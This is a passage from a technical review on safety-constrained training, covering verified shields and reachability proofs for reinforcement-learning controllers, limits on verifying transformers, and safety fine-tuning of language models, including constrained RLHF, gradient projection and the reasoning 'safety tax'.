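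None of the verifiers they tried could prove it safe. Several didn't support the network's pooling or output layers, and one returned "unknown". Another tool computed output bounds. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the horizontal position of the road's centre could lie anywhere from 9 to 107 pixels for the ordinary network, and from 8 to 107 for the constrained one. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image for both. The logic-based loss had reduced the violations a search could find, but it contained no bound, so it didn't train the network to be easier to verify.

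## Experiments with controllers and reinforcement learning

A controller outputs actions, and in reinforcement learning those actions also generate its training data, so a drone that learns by flying can crash long before training ends. By contrast, an image classifier that is unsafe halfway through training harms nobody, because it only outputs predictions.

Each action also changes the next input, so the specification has to cover whole trajectories. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $F$ describes the dynamics, a policy $\pi_\theta$ produces

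$$s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t)\big),$$

and safety over $K$ steps means that none of the first $K$ states is unsafe, whatever the allowed starting state. A verifier computes a set that contains every possible next state, passes that set through the policy and the dynamics again, and repeats this $K$ times. This is like verifying a network $K$ times as deep, and the bounds widen accordingly.

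For example, suppose a robot's position $x$ changes to $x + u$ at each step and the policy is $u = -x/2$, so the position halves every step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) treats $x$ and $u$ as independent. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, IBP adds the range of $u$, which is −0.5 to 0.5, and returns −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width.

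An *invariant set* makes the long simulation unnecessary. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the system can't leave it in one step. Proving that the system can't leave in one step therefore proves that it never reaches an unsafe state.

### Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning doesn't prove anything about individual trajectories. It treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process,

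$$\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_\theta) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total safety cost and $d$ a limit. If a collision costs 1 and $d$ is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred meets the constraint (ignoring any discount for later steps).

The usual baselines are PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier on the safety cost to PPO, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which chooses each update so that a local estimate of the cost stays within the limit. Neither needs a model of the environment or a verifier, so they are much easier to apply than methods that do.

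Setting $d$ to 0 doesn't guarantee safety, because the program estimates $J_C$ from a sample of episodes. A thousand episodes without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 0.3%. The learner also has to behave unsafely before it becomes safer, because the multiplier rises only after the learner has incurred some cost.

### How REVEL keeps every policy safe

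In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented REVEL, which runs a verifier inside the learning loop but never verifies a neural network. They had found that the tools available at the time couldn't verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

REVEL combines a neural network $f$ with a *shield* $g$, a simple controller made of linear pieces. The verifier proves the shield safe by finding an invariant set $\phi$. The combined policy is

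$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P^{\#}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow action $a$ in state $s$ in the worst case. The policy uses the network's action only if the next state is certain to lie in $\phi$, from where the shield can keep the system safe.

Suppose a car must not pass position 10, and the verifier has proved that the shield keeps it at or below 9.5. The wind can shift the car by up to 0.1 per step. At position 9, the network may move it forward by 0.3, since the worst case is 9.4. A move of 0.5 could take it to 9.6, so the shield acts instead. The car would still have been safe at 9.6, but the proof only covers positions up to 9.5.

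Training starts from a shield that an engineer has built and the verifier has proved safe. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** The program trains a network to imitate the shield and combines the two into a policy $h$.
2. **Update.** Ordinary policy gradients improve the network. The shield and $\phi$ stay fixed, so $h$ remains safe whatever happens to the network's weights.
3. **Project.** The program looks for a new safe shield that imitates $h$ as closely as possible. It cuts the state space into smaller regions and fits a linear controller in each.

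Here the projection step uses certified boxes for the linear controller's parameters. The program clips each gradient step on the imitation error to the current box, then computes a new box around the new controller. If each box is at least as large as a gradient step, clipping has no effect and the program only has to verify controllers near the path training takes. This is feasible because a linear controller with, for example, four state variables and two actions has only eight parameters.

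REVEL doesn't restrict the network's weights, because the shield replaces unsafe actions. Gradient descent therefore can't get trapped by a gap in the safe set, as it did in the one-weight example. The shield has to stay in place after training, though, since nobody has shown that the network is safe by itself. The published algorithm also rebuilds the network from the new shield at every lift, so the network loses anything it had learned that linear pieces can't reproduce.

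### The regret bound

Anderson and colleagues bound the average cost of the shields $g_1, \dots, g_T$ relative to the best possible shield $g^*$. With $J$ now standing for expected cost, so that lower is better,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T J(g_t)\Big] - J(g^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T + \epsilon} + \beta + L_J\,\zeta\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates, $\epsilon$ the error of the projection, $\beta$ the bias from sampling, $L_J$ the smoothness of the cost and $\zeta$ an upper limit on how often the shield acts. More rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term. The last term arises because the result doesn't depend on the network when the shield acts, so the gradient contains no information about that step.

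(The published proof includes a covariance term that doesn't shrink with $\zeta$, and then drops it. A simpler argument closes the gap. The shield removes at most a share $\zeta$ of the terms from the average that defines the gradient, and each term is bounded, so the error is at most proportional to $\zeta$.)

The bound offers limited reassurance about real training. It assumes the cost is convex in the policy. Anderson and colleagues computed five new shields per run, and with $T = 5$ the square root in the bound is at least 0.45. The bound is also relative to the best shield, so it doesn't limit how much reward a safe policy loses compared with an unconstrained one.

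### Reward, violations and time with REVEL

The experiments covered ten simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. The baselines were CPO and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Anderson and colleagues lowered CPO's tolerance for violations from its default of 25 to 1 and penalized DDPG for each violation. They also ran a version of REVEL that keeps its first shield throughout.

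The table gives the average number of safety violations per training run and the times REVEL spent on its network and on its shields. The last column is the total of the two times divided by the network time.

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network updates | Shield updates | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min | 3.8 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 157 min | 10.9 |
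| Road, two dimensions | 113 | 71 | 17 min | 325 min | 20.2 |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 213 min | 14.3 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 16 min | 425 min | 28.3 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12 | 1 | 72 min | 464 min | 7.4 |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 119 | 73 min | 361 min | 6.0 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min | 1.1 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min | 1.1 |
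| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 265 min | 4.6 |

REVEL is guaranteed not to violate the specification in any of the ten tasks, provided that the hand-built model of the worst-case dynamics is right. The implementation proves safety only for a fixed number of steps from any state in $\phi$. CPO was designed for safe exploration, yet it violated the specification more often than DDPG in five tasks and less often in four. On the pendulum, CPO committed almost 10,000 violations in 100,000 steps.

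The safety guarantee rarely reduced performance by much. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks, was slightly worse on two, and was presumably worse by a larger margin on the remaining one. It beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. Anderson and colleagues trained long enough for the baselines to level off, with less than 2% improvement over the last 25 episodes.

The larger effect was on training time. Except in the pendulum and cruise control tasks, which have simple safety properties, shields took up 87% of REVEL's time. In the slowest case, each of the five shield updates took about 85 minutes. The slowdowns in the table are approximate, because REVEL's network updates may not take exactly as long as a run of DDPG.

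The version with a fixed shield used the same hand-built controller and model as REVEL, but its invariant set never grew. REVEL outperformed it on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. On the task with an obstacle on the route, the fixed shield forced a sharp bend in the path, while REVEL's path was smooth. As with certified boxes, a proof that covers too little of the safe region can limit training, and renewing the proof recovers some of the lost performance.

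### Verifying longer and longer horizons

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies the neural controller itself. The verifier runs throughout training, but only the finished controller has a guarantee, and only for its first $K$ steps. The method also models the dynamics as a small ReLU network, so the controller and dynamics together form one deep network, and the verifier can compute differentiable bounds on every state the system could reach.

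The loss combines the reward, the violations observed in simulation and the verifier's bound. Early in training, a bound over 50 steps is too loose to be useful, so the program starts with a short horizon and extends it in stages. As the controller learns to be safe at step 50, it may become unsafe at step 20. To prevent this, the program stores the starting regions that violated the specification, or nearly did, and keeps training on them.

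The verifier also reuses earlier results. To bound step 20, it can start from the box it computed for step 15 and verify only the last five steps. Training sends gradients through that last segment alone, so memory use doesn't grow with the horizon. On a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 epochs of training on one starting region from 186 to 25 seconds. For a three-dimensional drone with an 8-step horizon, the time fell from 404 to 50 seconds.

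Restarting from a box can loosen the bounds. Suppose the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so if the verifier restarts after every step, its box is 16 times too wide after eight steps, a full turn. Linear bounds computed over all eight steps at once are exact. Wu and colleagues argue that the early bounds tend to be tight and that training tightens them further.

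After the last stage, the program often can't certify a single controller for every starting state. It then groups the starting regions where verification failed, trains a separate copy of the controller for each group and verifies again. In use, the system picks the controller certified for its starting state. On the three-dimensional drone, one controller was certified for 74.7% of the starting region, and several together covered all of it.

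The table compares this method with six others, including PPO-Lagrangian. "Steps verified" is the longest horizon over which the verifier certified the entire starting region as safe. The last column is the share of the starting region that PPO-Lagrangian kept safe in 500-step simulations. Wu and colleagues' method reached 100% in these simulations on every task.

| Task | Steps verified | Steps verified, best baseline | Reward | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, best baseline | Safe, PPO-Lagrangian |
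|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326 | 383 | 99.9% |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 303 | 393 | 87.8% |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 405 | 411 | 83.4% |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 371 | 374 | 99.7% |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 132 | 145 | 81.2% |

On the two-dimensional drone tasks, the reward was within 3% of the best baseline. On the three-dimensional drone it was 16% lower, although each average covers only ten episodes and the standard deviations there were 12 and 14. Each step on the drones lasts 0.02 seconds, so proofs over 50 and 15 steps cover only one second and 0.3 seconds of flight. The full 500-step episodes were safe in simulation but were not proved safe.

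The loss is much larger in lane following, where Wu and colleagues' controller earned 44% less reward than the best baseline, RESPO. The verifier certified RESPO for the full 80 steps on 99.8% of the starting region, but for only 7 steps on the whole region, which is the measure used in the table. Going from 99.8% to 100% therefore coincided with losing nearly half the reward. The specification can hardly account for this, since RESPO already met it almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues used a single controller for this task. Their technique of switching controllers might have kept a high-reward controller for most of the region and a cautious one for the rest.

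The timings show how much time reusing bounds saves. The paper doesn't report total training times or compare them with the baselines, so we can't tell from it how much time verification adds to training.

### Relaxed verification at every iteration

Chaudhury and colleagues removed the reward and trained controllers on the verifier's bounds alone. At each iteration, the program computes a box around the states reachable at each step. The loss falls as the centres of these boxes approach the goal, and rises with the boxes' volume and their overlap with obstacles.

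They relax the verifier by using CROWN, which computes linear bounds like those in CROWN-IBP, and applying it one step at a time, starting from the previous box. This is fast enough to run at every iteration and differentiable with respect to the controller's weights. The bounds are sound, but they enter the loss only as penalties.

On the obstacle course where the fast verifier couldn't certify a simple controller, a network with three small hidden layers steered the vehicle to its goal in 24 steps, and the same verifier proved that the vehicle avoided both obstacles. Another term in the loss rewards boxes that stop moving late in the trajectory. With this term, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the box at step 22 is an invariant set and the proof extends to all later steps. But this set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal was 1 by 1, so the vehicle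 provably stays near the goal but might not stop there.

Training took 44.5 seconds on a standard two-variable oscillator, compared with 187.6 seconds for an earlier method that also verified during training but estimated its gradients numerically. The newer method is faster because it differentiates the bound directly. This comparison doesn't show how much slower either method is than training without a verifier.

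The experiment described earlier, in which a strong reward for tight bounds left the controller's behaviour almost unchanged, is more relevant to the loss of performance. Training for provability reduced performance on that task very little, and by less than it did on lane following.

### Training a barrier function instead

A verifier can also work on a separate network that decides which actions are safe. A *control barrier function* $B$ is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative in every unsafe state. If the state changes at the rate $f(x,u)$ under action $u$, then for every state in the region some allowed action must satisfy

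$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but more and more slowly. Suppose a robot at position $x$ must not pass 1 and the action is its velocity. With $B(x) = 1 - x$ and $\alpha = 1$, the condition becomes $u \le 1 - x$. If the policy asks for a velocity of 0.5 at position 0.9, a filter reduces it to 0.1.

Control barrier functions are hard to design by hand for complicated systems, and a neural network trained to act as one has been checked only at its training points. *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2023) puts a branch-and-bound verifier in the training loop. The verifier divides the state space into regions and computes linear bounds on the network and its derivatives in each. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the barrier condition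 holds in a region, the verifier splits that region further. Training then continues with added data from the regions that still fail, as in the counterexample loops described earlier.

Wang reports that, on an inverted pendulum, the method certified a barrier network efficiently and produced a larger safe region than earlier neural barrier functions. The filter changes actions near the edge of this region, so it blocks many harmless actions when the region is small. Wang therefore trains the network to approximate a function whose safe region contains every state from which the system can stay safe.

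This arrangement also allows a program with a model of the dynamics to train and certify the barrier before the policy acts. The policy's weights can change freely, as in REVEL, while the filter keeps the policy's actions safe. Wang then used a trained barrier for safe policy learning in a two-dimensional navigation task. Both this task and the pendulum are small, which keeps the splitting manageable.

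### Why safe exploration can also help

None of these comparisons measures the effect of the safety constraint alone. Constraints can speed up learning by removing useless options. Suppose a learner tries 100 plans in random order, and one works while 60 end in a collision. Without a constraint, the learner needs about 50 attempts on average. If a shield blocks the 60 colliding plans in advance, the learner needs about 20, and the best plan stays the same. If the shield also blocked the plan that works, the task would be impossible.

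Something similar may explain why REVEL performed significantly better than DDPG in car racing. DDPG violated the specification about 5,000 times per run, and experience from colliding with an obstacle may not help much with reaching the goal. DDPG also trained with a penalty for violations, which can change what it learns even when the score excludes the penalty.

The safe methods also often start with more information. REVEL has a model of the worst-case dynamics and a hand-built controller for its first network to imitate, while DDPG and CPO have neither. For lane following, Wu and colleagues started from a controller already trained with another safe reinforcement learning method. A better starting point can hide how much a constraint slows training.

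The rules of the simulation can also link reward and safety. In the three-dimensional drone task, an episode ends if the drone tilts by more than 60 degrees, so an unsafe controller loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. RESPO was safe on only 21.3% of the starting region in this task and had the lowest reward, 79.

A fairer test would give an unconstrained learner the same starting controller and model as the constrained one, and score both on a reward that doesn't depend on safety. REVEL's fixed-shield version has the same starting controller and model as REVEL, but it is also constrained, so comparing the two shows only the benefit of updating the shield.

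## Evidence from large language models

The controllers in these experiments had few inputs and a specification that an engineer could write as a formula. A large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, has many inputs and no such specification. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from methods that measure safety on sampled text, without proving anything about text that wasn't sampled.

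### Two obstacles to a proof

In the notation of *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a specification for a language model consists of a set $D$ of token strings and a test $R$ that the model's answer to each string must pass. For ACAS Xu, $R$ only has to compare five numbers. For text, $R$ would have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and harm has no agreed formal definition. The same facts about a poison may help a nurse or a murderer. A learned classifier can serve as $R$, but a proof that the model meets the specification would then show only that the classifier accepts every answer, including the ones it misjudges.

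The size of $D$ is also a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and check its answers has to try all of them in the worst case. A verifier that examines the weights may do better, but it still needs a compact description of $D$, such as a logical formula.

The second obstacle is the model itself. Language models are usually transformers, networks built around *attention*, which replaces each token's value with a weighted average of values from many tokens. The weights come from the softmax function,

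$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}},$$

so each weight depends on every score $s_r$. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1 and their scores lie between −1 and 1. The average is always 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately finds that both lie between 0.12 and 0.88, and concludes that the output could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.76. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names as a further difficulty.

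*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact worst case for the softmax step when the verifier knows only a range for each score. The worst case always puts every score at one end of its range, and after sorting the tokens, the program checks only $K+1$ combinations for $K$ tokens instead of $2^K$. On a small classifier that splits a picture of a digit into 16 tokens and chooses between two digits, this raised the share of certified pictures from 20.3% to 77.8% for pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate test on synthetic attention problems, the method certified 18% of trials with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more, while prompts for language models often contain thousands of tokens.

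### The largest networks verified so far

A verifier also has to fit in memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed CROWN bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights. Splitting the work between two graphics cards cut the memory needed on each from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But the network had a single hidden layer, and they don't report proving any property of it. Their largest complete proof is for an image classifier with about 95 MB of weights. They give no running times for either network.

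Splitting the work this way also loosens the bounds in deeper networks, because the program falls back on interval bound propagation for some layers. For a digit classifier listed as 256×6, the bounds moved by up to 792. A second technique, which splits only the stored weights, leaves the bounds unchanged but saves only 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. During an exact search, the verifier uses most of the memory to store adjustable slopes for each ReLU in each subproblem. For the same digit classifier, these slopes took about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much as the weights.

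The annual verification competition is a better guide to what people try to verify with current tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 benchmarks, the largest of which uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and its designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The only benchmark that classifies sentences uses networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

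| Network | Size | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, on two graphics cards | 1.07 billion weights | Output bounds for input changes of up to 0.01, no proof reported | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 95 MB of weights | One competition property, proved | Not reported |
| VGG-16, competition task | 138 million parameters | Same class after changes to between 1 and 150,528 colour values | At most 6 hours for the whole benchmark |
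| Vision transformers, competition task | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value | At most 100 seconds per task |
| LipNeXt | 1 to 2 billion parameters | Same class after any change of limited total length | One pass through the network per image |

The image classifier in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is as large as a small language model because its design makes it unnecessary to search for input changes that flip its answer. Its output can't change by more than its input does, which means it has a *Lipschitz constant* of at most 1. If a two-way classifier with this constant chooses by the sign of its score, and an image scores 0.5, no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a classifier with a known constant can be certified with one forward pass.

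To keep the constant at 1, the weight matrices must be orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths. An ordinary gradient step would break this, so training multiplies each matrix $X$ by another orthogonal matrix:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k \exp(\Delta_k).$$

Here $\Delta_k$ comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative), which makes the exponential orthogonal. In two dimensions the exponential is a rotation, and composing rotations gives another rotation. The constraint therefore holds at every step without a verifier.

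In practice, the matrices are only approximately orthogonal during each epoch. Computing the full matrix exponential would be slow, so Hu and colleagues usually keep only the first few terms of its series. With three terms, a rotation by 0.03 radians stretches lengths by about one part in ten million, and 10,000 such steps would stretch them by about 0.1%. At the end of each epoch, the program corrects this error by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

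On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for changes of length 0.14. Under a stricter specification, with changes of length 1, ordinary accuracy was 16 points lower, at 41.0%, and certified accuracy was 22.4%. On a smaller set of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, though some of that gain would probably have come without the constraint. An epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes with 1 billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier certified network with 86 million.

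These results don't carry over easily to language. Hu and colleagues replaced attention with simple shifts of the image features, because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also argues that such bounds suit continuous embeddings better than strings, and that they prevent attention from focusing sharply on a few tokens. A small edit to a sentence can also change the right answer, as adding "not" often does. The certified boxes for hate-speech classifiers described earlier avoided these problems by leaving the language model fixed and certifying one linear layer above it.

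### Fine-tuning with a limit on a learned harm score

The closest substitute for a safety specification is a limit on a score that another network assigns. This approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and the language model then trains to earn a high reward. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues added a second learned model, the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the method as first training the reward and cost models, then fine-tuning the language model on a Lagrangian that combines them. Training maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, while the average harm score $c(x,y)$ must not exceed a limit $d$. This problem has the same form as reinforcement learning with limits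 on expected cost.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent version of the update. The program samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and a cost model of 7 billion parameters each, and uses the average cost to adjust the multiplier $\xi$. It then performs one PPO update with the reward

$$\tilde r = r - \xi c.$$

Adding the constraint to the update requires running the cost model on every sampled answer, which takes substantial extra computation when that model has 7 billion parameters. Adjusting $\xi$ takes negligible computation.

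A small example shows what such a limit allows. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely before fine-tuning. The harmful one has reward 3 and cost 2, and the cautious one has reward 1 and cost −1. RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a fixed multiplier is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \xi c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

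With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the model gives the harmful answer 88% of the time and earns an average reward of 2.76. When the average cost may not exceed a limit of $d = 0$, the multiplier settles at about 0.90 and the average reward falls to 1.67. The model still gives the harmful answer a third of the time, because two cautious answers offset the cost of one harmful answer. Lowering $d$ to −0.7 reduces that share to 10% and the average reward to 1.2, but no finite multiplier reduces the share to 0.

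Training estimates the average cost from a sample, as with the earlier limits on expected cost, and here the cost model can also be wrong. Nobody has therefore proved that the trained model meets even this limit across all prompts.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that the problem is concave in the policy, so finding the right multiplier would be a search over one number if training could choose the probabilities freely. The formula comes from this concavity. The paper's own method applies the multiplier during text generation and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning can only change the probabilities through the weights, where the problem isn't concave and gradient descent can still get stuck.

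Later work mostly simplifies or stabilises how the multiplier is adjusted. Primal-dual DPO (direct preference optimisation) removes the reinforcement learning stage by training the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It first trains a model on pairs ranked by helpfulness, then fine-tunes on pairs ranked by harm, using the first model as its source of reward information. The method has theoretical limits on how much reward is lost and how far the constraint is violated.

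*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses whether the final weights converge, which matters because developers deploy those weights rather than an average over training. It also describes two shortcuts from earlier work. One tries several fixed multipliers instead of adjusting one, and the other drops the multiplier and relabels the training pairs so that an answer that breaks the safety guidelines always counts as the worse one. All of these methods judge safety on sampled or labelled answers.

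One could isolate the effect on capability by training the same model for the same number of steps with $\xi$ fixed at 0, then comparing both models on tasks unrelated to harm. Comparing average rewards isn't enough, because a reward model may give a high score to a detailed answer to a harmful question. In the example above, the reward falls by more than a third even though the model has lost no ability.

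### Keeping updates away from safety-related directions

Another approach protects safety behaviour that a model already has while it learns something else. Let $h(\theta)$ be the average harm score on a set of test prompts, and let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be perpendicular unit vectors in weight space that span the directions in which small steps change $h$. The program can estimate them from gradients on those prompts. It then removes these components from each task gradient $g$ before taking a step:

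$$g' = g - \sum_{i=1}^k (u_i \cdot g)\, u_i .$$

If the vectors capture the gradient of $h$, a very small step along $g'$ leaves $h$ unchanged, but larger steps may not. Suppose $h = \theta_1 + \theta_2^2$, where a higher value means more harm, and training starts at $(0,0)$. The gradient of $h$ there is $(1,0)$, so the program blocks movement in $\theta_1$ and leaves $\theta_2$ free. If training on the task moves $\theta_2$ to 1, the harm score rises from 0 to 1 even though no step moved in the blocked direction. Recomputing the direction after each small step would largely prevent this, but it requires computing another gradient on the test prompts every time.

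This projection approximately preserves behaviour on the sampled prompts, but other prompts may depend on other directions. Unlike projection onto a certified box, it doesn't keep the weights inside a region proved safe.

Removing safety directions from the gradient should have little effect on learning unless the task uses the same directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing 100 directions from a random gradient would reduce its squared length by about one part in 70 million. Real gradients aren't random, and training a model to answer every question may move its weights directly along the directions that produce refusals. Memory is a more immediate problem. At two bytes per weight, one direction for the whole model takes 14 GB and a hundred take 1.4 TB, so a practical method has to use few directions, compress them or work on selected layers.

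It is uncertain whether a few directions are enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found localised components linked to refusal in particular model families. It warns that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a separable part of the network.

The same idea works in reverse, to protect reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method by Chen and colleagues that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Freezing a weight is equivalent to projecting out its axis, and it doesn't require storing any directions. The constraint is meant to limit the loss of capability, and the model's safety again has to be measured on test prompts.

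### Whether safety training lowers reasoning scores

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training them to do this can weaken their earlier safety training, and developers may then add another round of it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the effect of that round on reasoning as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

where $J_r$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ are the weights before safety training and $\theta$ the weights afterwards. A negative value is called the *safety tax*.

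The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on two safety datasets. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning about safety, and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal, whose examples are immediate refusals. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal also lowered the accuracy of two other 32-billion-parameter models by about 15 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

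The same model therefore lost more than four times as much accuracy with one dataset as with the other, so the data probably caused much of the loss. But DirectRefusal also made the model safer, so the two runs didn't reach the same level of safety. A fairer comparison would measure the best reasoning accuracy achievable at each harm score, much as the retuned experiments on certified training did for certified accuracy at each level of standard accuracy.

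The definition also counts every change after $\theta_0$ as an effect of safety training. Any further fine-tuning on short answers might teach a model to reason less, whatever the answers are about. A control run on harmless questions with equally short answers would separate the effect of answer length from that of safety content. *Safety Tax* tested safety training only as a separate stage after reasoning training, so its results don't show how much a model would lose if it were trained on both together.

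Evidence on the form of the data only partly supports the suspicion about short answers. *STAR-1* (2025) trained models on 1,000 safety examples, with and without the written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning lowered safety performance by 36.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 14.1% for one with 7 billion and 5.1% for one with 8 billion. *STAR-1* attributes the narrowing gap to model size, but something else must explain part of it, because the last two models are almost the same size. Ordinary language models did better without the reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites a separate finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. The best examples for reasoning models may therefore include a short piece of reasoning.

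Other remedies also change the data or the training procedure. RealSafe-R1 takes safety examples from an existing reasoning model and filters them for quality. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of safety reasoning, selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and then uses reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards". These rewards are based on checks of individual sampled answers, which differ from formal verification because they prove nothing about answers the model hasn't given.

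*EvalSafetyGap* concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. The large gap between SafeChain and DirectRefusal supports that advice, but it doesn't show that the loss of reasoning accuracy can reach zero. Even SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points.

### Conditions on whole training runs

Developers have also begun to set conditions on entire runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It aspires to make that documentation a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI's related monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training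 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow model releases. These conditions determine whether a run may continue, but they don't restrict which weights gradient descent can reach during the run.
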